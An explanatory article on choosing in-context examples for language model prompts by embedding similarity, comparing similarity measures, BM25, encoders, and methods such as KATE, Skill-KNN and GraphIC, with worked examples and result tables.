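# Retrieving In-Context Examples by Embedding Similarity: Similarity Measures, Bank Size and Diversity

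## How examples are retrieved for a prompt

Retrieving in-context examples by embedding similarity means searching a bank of solved cases for the few that most resemble each new input. These cases are then included in the language model's prompt. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu et al., 2024) surveys 22 papers on the approach, with uses including sentiment analysis, question answering, translation and writing database queries.

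The method depends on in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). An example, which many papers call a "demonstration", is an input paired with its output. The query is the new input that the model must answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) made this ability widely known with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Until then, the usual way to adapt a model to a new task was fine-tuning, which changes the weights and typically takes thousands of labelled examples. On Natural Questions, a test built from questions people typed into a search engine, GPT-3 answered 14.6% correctly with only an instruction, 23.0% with one example and 29.9% with 64.

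### Fixed, random and retrieved examples

The simplest way to choose examples is to use a fixed set. A developer writes or picks k examples once, and every query gets the same k examples in its prompt. This requires no search, and the developer can check the whole prompt by eye. But Luo and colleagues point out that when queries vary a lot, a set that suits one query may have little to do with the next.

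Brown and colleagues drew k examples at random from the task's training data for each test question. This method, known as the random baseline, is the standard comparison for more sophisticated methods. Its accuracy can depend heavily on which examples are drawn. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3 with five random sets of examples, changing nothing else, on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. Four of the sets led to accuracies between 93.9% and 95.8%, while the fifth led to 86.9%.

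A retrieval system stores solved cases in an example bank and looks up a new set of them for each query. The bank can hold tens of thousands of cases, far more than would fit in one prompt, so the system needs a quick way to find the few that resemble the query. One way is to count shared words. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, a word-matching formula called BM25 beat random selection at almost every number of examples. Comparing embeddings did as well as BM25 or slightly better.

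### From a text to a ranked list

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and an encoder is the model that produces it. The list has the same length whether the text is one word or a page, and the encoder is trained so that texts with related meanings get lists that are close together. One example is EmbeddingGemma 2, an encoder that Google released in October 2026. According to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026), the encoder splits a text into small pieces, computes a list of numbers for each piece based on the whole text, and averages these lists. It then converts the average into 768 numbers and scales the resulting vector to length one, so every text becomes a point on a sphere in 768 dimensions.

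Encoders of this kind save time because each text needs encoding only once. Before them, the accurate way to compare two sentences was to feed both into a model together. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) reports that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way with BERT, a language model of the time, takes about 50 million runs of the model, or some 65 hours on one graphics processor. The paper's own encoder turned the 10,000 sentences into embeddings in about five seconds, and comparing them took about a hundredth of a second.

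The basic procedure, top-k retrieval, follows directly from this:

1. Encode the bank. Run the input of each of the n examples through the encoder and store the embedding beside the example. This happens once, before any query arrives.
2. Encode the query with the same encoder.
3. Score every example by the similarity between its embedding and the query's.
4. Take the k examples with the highest scores.
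5. Put them in an order, for instance most similar first.
6. Build the prompt: each chosen input with its output, then the query with the output left blank.

In this basic version the encoder sees only the inputs of the stored examples, since the query has no output yet to compare with theirs. The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a query embedding **q** and an example embedding **x** it is

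cos(**q**, **x**) = (**q** · **x**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**x**‖),

where the dot product **q** · **x** multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖**q**‖ is the length of **q**. The score runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. When all embeddings have length one, the denominator is 1 and only the dot product remains. Other scores exist, among them plain distance, and for embeddings of length one distance gives the same ranking.

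Suppose a shop wants a model to send customers' messages to the right department. The query is "My parcel still hasn't arrived", with the made-up two-dimensional embedding (0.80, 0.60). The bank holds five messages that staff have already sorted.

| Stored message | Department | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | Delivery | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| The courier left my package in the rain | Delivery | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
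| Please refund the parcel I sent back | Billing | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.60 |
| You charged my card twice | Billing | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 |
| I can't log in | Account | (0.28, −0.96) | −0.35 |

The first score is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.96, and the others come out the same way. With k = 3 the system takes the top three rows and writes this prompt:

```
Where is my order? -> Delivery
The courier left my package in the rain -> Delivery
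Please refund the parcel I sent back -> Billing
My parcel still hasn't arrived ->
```

The model continues the text, most likely with "Delivery". "Where is my order?" ranks first even though it shares only the word "my" with the query, which shows the advantage of embedding similarity over word matching. The refund message, retrieved because it concerns a parcel, is a more doubtful choice. It may help the model distinguish between the departments, or it may bias the answer toward Billing. Setting k = 2 would exclude it, but then the prompt would show only Delivery examples.

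A real bank differs mainly in size. Each query requires one run of the encoder and a fast comparison with each example in the bank. For very large banks, an index avoids most of these comparisons. Reimers and Gurevych cite a search through more than 40 million Quora questions that takes a few milliseconds. The language model still runs once per query, as it would with random examples.

### KATE, the founding experiment

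In a paper that appeared in revised form in 2022, Liu and colleagues showed that this works on a large language model. They started with a deliberately crude comparison, building two prompts for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, one from the 10 closest examples in the training set and the other from the 10 farthest. GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer to 46.0% of the questions with the closest examples and 31.0% with the farthest. The result mostly justified a proper test, because the sample was small and the farthest examples are a weaker baseline than random ones.

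For that test they named the procedure KATE ("kNN-augmented in-context example selection", where kNN means "k nearest neighbours") and ran it on full test sets with different encoders. One version used RoBERTa-large, a general language model not trained to compare sentences. Others used the same model after further training on sentence pairs, first on whether one sentence follows from the other and then also on how similar people judge the two to be. They also included a baseline that copies the answer of the nearest stored examples instead of using GPT-3.

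| Percent correct | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt (k) | 64 | 64 | 10 | 3 |
| Random examples | 28.6 | 41.0 | 59.2 | 87.95 |
| Copying the neighbours' answer, no GPT-3 | 24.0 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 50.20 |
| KATE, general encoder | 40.0 | 47.7 | 57.5 | 91.99 |
| KATE, encoder tuned on inference | 40.8 | 50.6 | 60.9 | 90.40 |
| KATE, tuned on inference, then similarity | 41.6 | 50.2 | 62.4 | 90.20 |
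| KATE, encoder tuned on sentiment | – | – | – | 93.43 |

On Natural Questions, retrieval raised GPT-3's score from 28.6 to 41.6, above the 34.5 scored by T5, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task. Copying the nearest neighbour's answer scored 24.0, so GPT-3 did more than copy answers from the retrieved examples. However, this copying baseline was weak because it used the untuned encoder. Reimers and Gurevych had found that embeddings taken in the same way from BERT track human judgments of similarity poorly, with an average correlation of 0.29 against about 0.75 for their own encoder. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, copied answers with a better retriever and reached 26.7, still well below KATE's 41.6.

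Some of KATE's 13-point gain on Natural Questions probably came from prompts that already contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues had annotators compare 1,000 of the dataset's test questions with its training set, which was also KATE's example bank. For 32.5% of them, the training set contained a paraphrase with the same answer, usually differing by a word or two. Their copying method scored 69.4% on those questions and zero on questions whose answer occurred nowhere in the training set. Liu and colleagues did not split their Natural Questions results by overlap, so their KATE paper doesn't show how much of the gain came from it. TriviaQA has about the same overlap (33.6%), but the best version of KATE gained only 3.2 points there, perhaps because GPT-3 could already answer more of the questions.

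The paper's own cases show that retrieved examples can help by supplying a fact or by showing what kind of answer a question could call for. Asked which city had Zeus as its patron god, GPT-3 answered "Athens" with random examples and "Olympia", the expected answer, with retrieved ones, one of which mentioned the statue of Zeus at Olympia. Asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, it answered "the library of Congress" with random examples and named Melvil Dewey with retrieved ones. None of those retrieved examples mentioned Dewey, but they showed that "where from" could call for a person, because they asked where the formula for the area of a circle came from (Archimedes) and where the name Jack Russell came from (Reverend John Russell).

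A third task, ToTTo, gives cleaner evidence that retrieval helps without near-duplicates. The model writes a sentence describing selected cells of a Wikipedia table, and BLEU measures how closely its wording matches a human reference. With two examples per prompt, retrieval with the general encoder raised BLEU from 28.4 to 41.0, while copying the nearest example's sentence scored 14.1. Retrieval also helped on unfamiliar tables, though less. The gain was 8.0 points on tables that shared no column headings with the bank, compared with 17.2 on tables that shared many.

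The choice of encoder affected accuracy, and no encoder was best on every dataset. Training the encoder on sentence pairs improved retrieval for all three question sets, and on TriviaQA it raised the score from 57.5 to above the 59.2 obtained with random examples. On the IMDB film reviews, where the bank was the SST-2 sentences, the same training lowered accuracy from 91.99 to about 90. The random baseline there had a standard deviation of 2.74 points across runs, so the smaller gains over it are weak evidence that retrieval helped. The encoder tuned on sentiment did best, with 93.43. But a simple vote among the three nearest neighbours it retrieved already reached 92.46, and GPT-3 added less than one point, so a task-tuned encoder can do most of the task itself.

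Liu and colleagues also varied the number of examples, the bank size and the example order on Natural Questions. They tried 5, 10, 20, 35 and 64 examples per prompt. More examples helped both methods, and KATE beat random selection even with five. They then tested subsets of the bank with 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 70,000 examples, keeping 64 per prompt. KATE's score rose as the bank grew while the random baseline hardly changed, which makes sense because a larger bank is more likely to contain an example close to the query, and random selection doesn't look for one. Order made little difference. The score was 41.6 with the most similar example first, 42.8 with it last, and 42.0, 42.5 and 42.0 with three random orders. On WebQuestions and TriviaQA, putting the most similar example first was slightly better.

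These results date from GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens (word pieces) at a time. Later models accept far longer prompts, but researchers still use the procedure. In *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran plain top-k retrieval on newer open models and found that the benefit depended heavily on the task. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 46.4% with random examples to 66.3% with retrieved ones. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it rose only from 92.0% to 92.9%. A smaller Llama model did marginally worse with retrieved examples than with random ones on a test of common sense. In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu (2026) still begin with cosine similarity, but use it only to pull 20 candidates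 from the bank, which a second model then reranks by how useful each looks for the query.

That second ranking addresses whether the examples most similar to a query are also the most useful, a question KATE left open. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) describes a geometry problem on which a closely similar example led the model to use the wrong method, while a less similar one with the right structure helped. KATE also left open what else a model takes from examples besides the task. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that when an example shares much of its wording with the query, models often copy its intermediate steps and sometimes its final conclusion.

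## Choosing what to embed and how to measure similarity

The designer of a retrieval system has to choose which text to embed and which formula to use to compare the embeddings. The formula is the easier choice, because the common formulas all give the same ranking when the encoder outputs vectors of length one.

### Cosine similarity, dot product and distance

Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the two embeddings. The plain dot product also depends on their lengths, and so does Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the two points. For a query embedding **q** and an example embedding **x** with d numbers each, that distance is

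‖**q** − **x**‖ = √((q₁ − x₁)² + (q₂ − x₂)² + … + (q_d − x_d)²).

Here a smaller number means a closer match. Squaring the distance and multiplying out gives

‖**q** − **x**‖² = ‖**q**‖² + ‖**x**‖² − 2 **q** · **x**.

If both vectors have length one, the right-hand side becomes 2 − 2 cos(**q**, **x**). A higher cosine then means a smaller distance, so ranking by either measure gives the same k examples. In the shop example, the query (0.80, 0.60) and the message "Where is my order?" (0.60, 0.80) have a squared distance of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.96.

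With unequal lengths the formulas can disagree completely. Take the same query and three stored vectors:

| Stored vector | Length | Cosine | Dot product | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.60, 0.80) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| B = (0.00, 2.00) | 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| C = (2.40, 1.80) | 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Cosine similarity ranks them C, A, B. The dot product ranks B above A because B is twice as long, even though its direction is much less similar to the query's. Distance ranks A first and C last. As Feng and Watanabe (2026) point out in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, the query's length doesn't affect the first two rankings, because it multiplies every dot product by the same amount.

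Whether a vector's length carries useful information depends on how the encoder was trained. According to *Magnitude Matters* (2025), length can reflect sentence length or word frequency, so a long, generic sentence may score highly without being a good match. But Feng and Watanabe found that an encoder can learn to use length well. They trained a search encoder called Contriever with the dot product and with cosine similarity, then tested it on BEIR, a collection of document searches unlike those in training. It scored 43.5 out of 100 for ranking quality with the dot product and 41.0 with cosine. When they started instead from a general language model and trained on 82,000 examples, the scores were 15.4 with the dot product and 42.6 with cosine. These tests concern documents rather than in-context examples, but they support using the measure that the encoder's developers used in training.

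### Does a cosine measure meaning?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that for some models the cosine similarity of two embeddings is arbitrary, so a cosine of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that two texts are 80% alike. They studied recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item so that the dot product of the two predicts the user's interest.

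Suppose a user has the vector (3, 1) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predicted interest is 4 for the first film and 2 for the second, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the first number of every film vector by three and dividing the first number of every user vector by three changes the user to (1, 1) and the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1). The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8. Training based only on the predictions does not favour either version.

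Steck and colleagues proved this for linear models under one of two common training objectives. The other objective gives a single solution, though they left open whether its cosines match meaning best. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, equally good solutions differed greatly in which items appeared similar. They expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems but did not test any.

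*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the mathematics but rejects the general warning. Modern sentence encoders usually scale vectors to length one during training, so training acts on the cosines themselves. Bouhsine argues that this removes the freedom to rescale. The formal proof slightly overstates this. If the two films above have length one, stretching one coordinate and shrinking the other can preserve both lengths while moving their cosine from 0 to 0.5. With thousands of varied texts, such a rescaling is practically impossible because it would have to preserve every length at once. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Steck and colleagues themselves proposed training on cosine similarity as a remedy.

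According to both papers, scaling the vectors after training is a poor substitute, so the warning still applies to embeddings from a general language model, as in the version of KATE that used RoBERTa without further training. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) measured the effect on small image classifiers by transforming their internal vectors and adjusting the next layer to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but about two of each item's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity changed.

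Cosine scores don't have a fixed meaning, even with a well-trained encoder. *Magnitude Matters* reports that the embeddings of many language models crowd into a narrow cone, so nearly every pair of texts gets a high score. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) similarly reports that cosines between the vectors language models assign to single word pieces are mostly positive and almost never near −1. Crowding alone doesn't harm top-k retrieval, which uses only the order of the scores. But a fixed cut-off such as "use only examples above 0.8" could admit almost everything with one encoder and almost nothing with another.

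Other distortions can change the order. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines between BERT's word embeddings understate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgments, even after accounting for words with several meanings.

### Scores that match words

Retrieval can also do without a trained encoder. TF-IDF ("term frequency–inverse document frequency") represents a text as a list with one entry for each word in the bank's vocabulary. The entry for word t in example **x** is

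f(t, **x**) × ln(n / n_t),

where f(t, **x**) is the number of times the word occurs in the example, n is the bank size and n_t is the number of examples that contain the word. A word found in every example gets a weight of zero, and rare words weigh most. The system then compares these lists by cosine similarity. Gerard Salton and colleagues proposed this kind of ranking in 1975, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), embedding retrieval keeps the same geometry and changes only how the vectors arise.

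BM25 refines the idea. A common form adds up the following over the words t of the query:

ln(1 + (n − n_t + 0.5) / (n_t + 0.5)) × f(t, **x**)(k₁ + 1) / [f(t, **x**) + k₁(1 − b + b|**x**| / L)].

The logarithm again gives rare words more weight. |**x**| is the number of words in the example, and L is the average across the bank. The constant k₁ (unrelated to k, the number of examples) controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls the penalty for long examples. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) uses the typical values k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75.

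TF-IDF and BM25 both rank a Billing message first for the shop's Delivery query, "My parcel still hasn't arrived", because neither method treats "parcel" and "order" as related. Only two of the query's words occur in the bank. "My" appears in three of the five messages, and "parcel" appears only in "Please refund the parcel I sent back". That Billing message scores 0.40 with TF-IDF and 1.25 with BM25, while "Where is my order?" scores 0.05 and 0.62.

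In practice BM25 can do much better than this suggests, particularly on long documents, which have many words to match. In *Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026), a study of searching documents and stored conversations, BM25 found more of the relevant texts in its top ten than any other method on a long-document test. It averaged 63.3% across eight tests, and 69.3% when combined with a small Qwen3 encoder from 2025.

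How BM25 compares with embedding retrieval also depends on the language model that receives the examples. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used either BM25 or the embedding model bge-large-en-v1.5 to retrieve examples from one kind of reasoning task to help with another. In one test, the examples were logic problems and the queries were ordering puzzles. Gemma 3 4B solved 61.0% of the puzzles without examples, 58.7% with examples chosen by embeddings and 41.3% with examples chosen by BM25. Gemma 3 27B solved 77.7% without examples, 86.0% with embeddings and 86.7% with BM25. On the larger model, the two methods scored within about five points of each other for every pair of tasks, and neither was consistently better. Poorly matched examples seem to hurt small models more, so a BM25 system that works with one model needs to be retested before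 it is used with a smaller one.

Word matching also requires the query and the indexed text to be in the same language. The index therefore has to contain the source-language side of each stored pair, which is English for translation out of English and the other language for translation into English. An earlier project by the Indian-language system's team always indexed Spanish, whatever the direction. The team didn't notice the mistake because the task never required translation into Spanish.

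### Encoders compared on translation

Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *In-Context Example Selection via Similarity Search Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, ran one of the broadest comparisons of encoders for this purpose. They translated 1,012 English sentences into French, German, Swahili and Wolof, a West African language, with examples from a bank of 997 professional translations. They tested five multilingual encoders against BM25, plain RoBERTa and random selection. Their main score, laCOMET, is an automatic measure of translation quality that gives zero to an empty translation or one in the wrong language. These are the results for Mistral 7B with ten examples:

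| Selection method | French | German | Swahili | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.6 | 85.5 | 33.8 | 36.0 |
| Plain RoBERTa | 86.8 | 85.9 | 37.3 | 42.0 |
| BM25 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 41.4 | 43.3 |
| LASER2 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| LaBSE | 87.0 | 85.6 | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| E5 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| Embed v3 | 87.0 | 85.9 | 43.3 | 44.7 |
| SONAR | 87.0 | 85.9 | 43.5 | 46.1 |

Retrieval helped most with the languages a model was weakest in. For French and German, no method gained more than half a point over random selection. For Swahili and Wolof, SONAR gained about 10 points and beat both BM25 and RoBERTa. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern. Gemma 7B could already translate into Swahili, scoring 79.8 with random examples, and SONAR added only 0.9 points, slightly less than BM25. On Wolof, which Gemma handled badly, SONAR added 7.8 points.

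The translations may still be poor despite the large gains in laCOMET. BLEU, which measures matching wording, rose only from 2.9 to 5.4 for Mistral on Swahili and from 2.7 to 3.7 on Wolof. Part of the laCOMET improvement comes from the model answering in the right language more often, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than a 10-point gain suggests. COMET, the measure underlying laCOMET, is also less reliable for Wolof, which its encoder doesn't cover.

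Zebaze and colleagues suggest that plain RoBERTa fell behind because it wasn't trained to compare sentences. The encoders that were made for this performed similarly to one another, although they chose quite different examples. Even the two that agreed most, E5 and Embed v3, shared an average of only 5.87 of their ten examples. A query can evidently have many equally good sets of examples, so a system hasn't necessarily got worse if it returns different ones after a change of encoder.

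Newer encoders are clearly better at general search. In *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), the score for English document retrieval rises from 61.83 with the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) to 69.44 with the largest (8 billion), while the score for judging sentence similarity rises only from 86.57 to 88.58. Neither test measures whether an example helps a language model answer, and few studies directly compare the newest encoders on that question. Several 2026 studies of example retrieval still use older encoders such as bge-large-en-v1.5.

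A newer encoder may not retrieve better examples. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) compares four language models, from Llama 2 to Qwen3, as encoders for choosing training data. The models trained on the selected data scored between 87.44% and 87.69% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the newest encoder's selection scored 0.05 points higher than the oldest's. Choosing training data isn't the same as choosing examples for a prompt, but the result suggests testing a new encoder on the task itself before re-encoding a large bank.

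### The input, the output or something else

Changing the text that goes into the encoder can matter more than changing the encoder. *GraphIC* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) illustrates why with a problem about Marissa, who is hiking a 12-mile trail. She walks the first 4 miles in one hour and the next 2 miles in another hour. How fast must she walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour overall?

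Retrieval by BERT embeddings found another hiking problem, in which Jeannie walks 12 miles up a mountain at 4 miles per hour and returns at 6, and the task is to find her total time. The story is similar to Marissa's, but the solution method is different. Jeannie's time is the sum of two divisions, 12/4 + 12/6 = 5 hours. Marissa's speed is the remaining distance divided by the remaining time, (12 − 4 − 2) / (12/4 − 2) = 6 miles per hour. With examples like Jeannie's in the prompt, the model calculated that Marissa had no distance left to walk.

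In a better example, Rachel has eight hours to stuff 1,500 envelopes and stuffs 135 in the first hour and 141 in the second. To finish on time, she must average (1,500 − 135 − 141) / (8 − 2) = 204 per hour for the rest. This problem has the same structure as the hike problem, though the story is different, and with examples of this kind the model got Marissa's speed right.

Embedding only the input takes little compute and works when similar wording usually means a similar task, as with the shop's messages. Leaving out parts of the input that carry little information about the task helps. In *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning*, An, Zhou and colleagues (2023) turned questions into database queries, using inputs that contained a question and a description of the database. For plain embedding retrieval, they embedded only the question because the database description was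 long and largely irrelevant.

A designer can also embed each stored example's input and output together. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* describes an index that does this, while the query embedding covers only the input. The drawback is that queries and stored examples are then embedded from different kinds of text. A long worked solution could dominate a stored example's embedding, even though the query contains no solution to compare with it.

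For translation, a multilingual encoder can compare an English query directly with the stored translations. When Zebaze and colleagues tried this, results for French and German were about the same as when they compared English with English. For Swahili and Wolof, some encoders, such as LaBSE, did worse, probably because they had been trained on less text in those languages.

To estimate how much matching on outputs could help, An and colleagues chose examples whose outputs were similar to each query's correct output. On Spider, a test of writing database queries, this raised one OpenAI model's accuracy to 78.6%, compared with 72.8–74.0% when they matched on questions. A real system doesn't have access to the correct output, but it can try to predict something about it.

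For some tasks, a simple description of a sentence's form is enough to choose useful examples. Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026), in *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, asked models to work out which word in a sentence depends on which. They described each sentence with 306 numbers, mostly counts of parts of speech and of adjacent pairs of them, such as an adjective followed by a noun. They chose the three examples with the highest cosine similarity to the query, considering only sentences that weren't much longer than it. The share of words with the correct link and label was 72.4% with one model and 73.2% with another. Sentence embeddings gave 70.5% with both, and a fixed set of examples gave 67.3% and 65.3%. Some of the gain over sentence embeddings may come from the length filter, which the embedding method didn't use.

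### Skill-KNN: embedding a description of the skill

An and colleagues' own method, Skill-KNN, replaces each question with a short description of the skill it requires. It works as follows:

1. A person picks 16 examples from the bank and describes the skill behind each. For "Show all majors", the description is that the task requires selecting distinct values in a column.
2. A language model reads these 16 cases and writes a similar description for every other example in the bank.
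3. An ordinary encoder turns the descriptions into embeddings, which the system stores.
4. When a query arrives, the language model describes its skill in the same way, and the encoder embeds that description.
5. The system finds the four stored descriptions with the highest cosine similarity and puts their original questions and answers in the prompt.

The descriptions leave out the subject matter, so a question about students can retrieve one about football players if both need the same database operation. The wording of a description depends on the order of the 16 cases, so the researchers also tried generating five descriptions per question with the cases shuffled. One variant averages the five embeddings. Another compares every description of the query with every description of the example and keeps the highest score.

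This table gives the percentage of correct answers for the basic version. Both retrieval methods use the same Sentence-BERT encoder.

| Selection method | Spider, text-chat-davinci-002 | Spider, code-cushman-002 | Spider, GPT-4 | GSM8K, text-chat-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.9 | 72.2 | 76.1 | 69.1 |
| Embedding the question | 73.0 | 67.6 | 76.7 | 69.9 |
| Embedding the skill (Skill-KNN) | 76.8 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 71.0 |

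On Spider, embedding the question was barely better than random selection for two models and clearly worse for the third, while embedding the skill helped all three. Both used the same encoder, so the rewriting explains the difference. The bank and the test questions had no databases in common, so shared subject matter was especially unhelpful. On GSM8K, embedding the skill gained only about one point over ordinary retrieval. The method requires one extra language model call for each example in the bank and at least one more for each query, but no training, so adding new examples is easy.

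### GraphIC: comparing the steps of a solution

GraphIC compares problems by the steps used to solve them. For each example in the bank, a language model rewrites the worked solution as a list of operations, such as "add these two numbers" and "divide that result by 20". A program turns the list into what Fu and colleagues call a thought graph, in which each point is a step and an arrow leads from one step to another that uses its result. Each step has a label that leaves out the numbers, such as "divide", and an encoder embeds that label.

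A query has no worked solution, so the language model drafts one and converts it into a graph. The draft can be wrong, but even a wrong draft often contains many of the right steps, and the system uses it only for retrieval.

To compare two graphs, GraphIC learns which steps tend to follow which in the example, then checks how well that pattern fits the query. In a simplified form, let **x**ᵢ be the embedding of step i and **z**ᵢ the sum of the embeddings of the steps that feed into it. For a graph G and a matrix W, define

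A(W; G) = Σᵢ **z**ᵢᵀ W **x**ᵢ.

This sum is large when W turns the earlier steps into something close to the next step. The system finds the W, of a fixed overall size, that makes the sum largest for the stored example, then uses that W to calculate A(W; G) for the query's graph as the similarity score. If division usually follows subtraction in the example, a query with the same sequence scores highly. The full method also passes information from more distant steps and from the start of the solution, and restricts W to a simple form that is quick to compute.

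Unlike cosine similarity, this score can change if you swap the example and the query. A long problem that contains a short one can show how to solve the short one, but the short one may be little help with the long one.

Fu and colleagues tested the method with eight examples per prompt on maths problems (GSM8K and AQUA), programming tasks (MBPP) and logical deductions (ProofWriter). The first two columns of figures give the average over all four datasets, and the rest give the results for Llama 3.1 8B on each one.

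| Percent correct | GPT-4o-mini, average | Llama, average | GSM8K | AQUA | MBPP | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.54 | 66.46 | 78.86 | 53.15 | 57.72 | 76.10 |
| BM25 | 75.69 | 66.08 | 77.71 | 46.85 | 62.0 | 77.75 |
| BERT embeddings | 74.85 | 64.77 | 74.15 | 50.39 | 60.8 | 73.75 |
| Skill-KNN | 75.50 | 65.69 | 77.56 | 50.39 | 60.8 | 74.00 |
| GraphIC | 78.26 | 70.83 | 79.98 | 57.48 | 61.6 | 84.25 |

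GraphIC had the best average with both models and also beat four retrievers that require training. On average, BM25 did about as well as random selection, and retrieval by BERT embeddings did worse. Skill-KNN, which was so effective on database queries, brought no gain here, so its success doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds of reasoning.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks, partly because the embedding baseline is plain BERT, which measures sentence similarity poorly. A modern sentence encoder might have done better. The gains are also uneven. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini already scored 92.90% with random examples, which left little room for improvement, and GraphIC raised the score to 93.48%.

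The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With Llama, embedding the list of operations as text, without any graph, raised GSM8K from 74.15% to 78.31% and ProofWriter from 73.75% to 82.50%, most of the gain on both. On AQUA it added only 0.4 points, and the graph and its score supplied almost all of the improvement. For many tasks, a designer could try the simpler version first: have a model draft a solution, reduce it to its operations and embed those with an ordinary encoder. Each query would still need extra language model calls before the model could start on the real answer, which makes the method hard to justify for a task like sorting a shop's messages.

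## When similar examples do not help, and how to select by usefulness

Even with a modern encoder, the examples most similar to a query can be worse than the least similar ones. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* compares prompts built from the k most similar and the k least similar training examples, with examples chosen without retrieval as a baseline. The researchers embedded only the questions, using Qwen3-Embedding-4B, and ranked the training set by cosine similarity to each test question. The prompts built from this ranking kept each example's answer and any worked solution. The results are averages over five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Qwen3 8B and 14B.

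On BANKING77, where the task is to match a bank customer's message to one of 77 intents, the most similar examples consistently beat the least similar. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels, the most similar examples consistently did worse than the least similar ones or examples chosen without retrieval.

The researchers explain that similar questions can need different procedures, as the two hiking problems did. Two bank messages with similar wording usually have the same intent, so the label for one usually fits the other, but the method that solves one problem may not solve a similar one. In the geometry query mentioned earlier, a right-angled triangle has short sides of 60 and 80, and a perpendicular from the right angle divides the longest side in two. The task is to find the length of the part next to the side of 80. The longest side is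 100, and comparing similar triangles gives 80 × 80/100 = 64. The retrieved example also describes right-angled triangles in a diagram, but its triangles have angles of 30° and 60°, so its solution halves a length of 24 twice, which does not work for the query.

The similar and dissimilar sets also differed in example order, which could have affected the comparison. The similar sets began with their closest example, placing it farthest from the query in the prompt, while the dissimilar sets ended with theirs. On the reasoning tasks, accuracy varied more between random orders as the number of examples grew, whereas on classification it stayed stable. GPT-5.2's geometry score rose by up to 5.42 points when the examples were arranged so that their embeddings gradually changed direction.

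### Reasoning models and worked solutions

Similar examples failed on these tasks both for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and for other models. When given more worked examples chosen without retrieval, reasoning models generally improved, while the other models, even Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, were unstable and often got worse. With 128 examples, Qwen3 14B solved 73.07% of the geometry problems with reasoning on and 65.76% with it off.

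Some of that benefit came from the procedures in the examples. The researchers kept all 128 questions and answers but replaced every worked solution with the one from the first example. Qwen3 14B's score fell from 73.07% to 70.56%. With 16 examples, the same change did not lower the score. A retriever that compares only questions doesn't use these procedures to choose examples.

*From Harm to Help* found that worked examples can also hurt reasoning models. The researchers took problems from AIME 2025, a maths competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and retrieved the closest questions to each from a bank of 114,000. The examples came with long, high-quality solutions, yet all five models did worse than with no examples. One example lowered AIME accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%.

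The two studies made different comparisons, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* compared small and large numbers of dataset solutions, from 16 examples upward, while *From Harm to Help* compared one to three very long solutions with none. *From Harm to Help* also had no random baseline, so the drop may come from long solutions in general as well as from misleading similarity.

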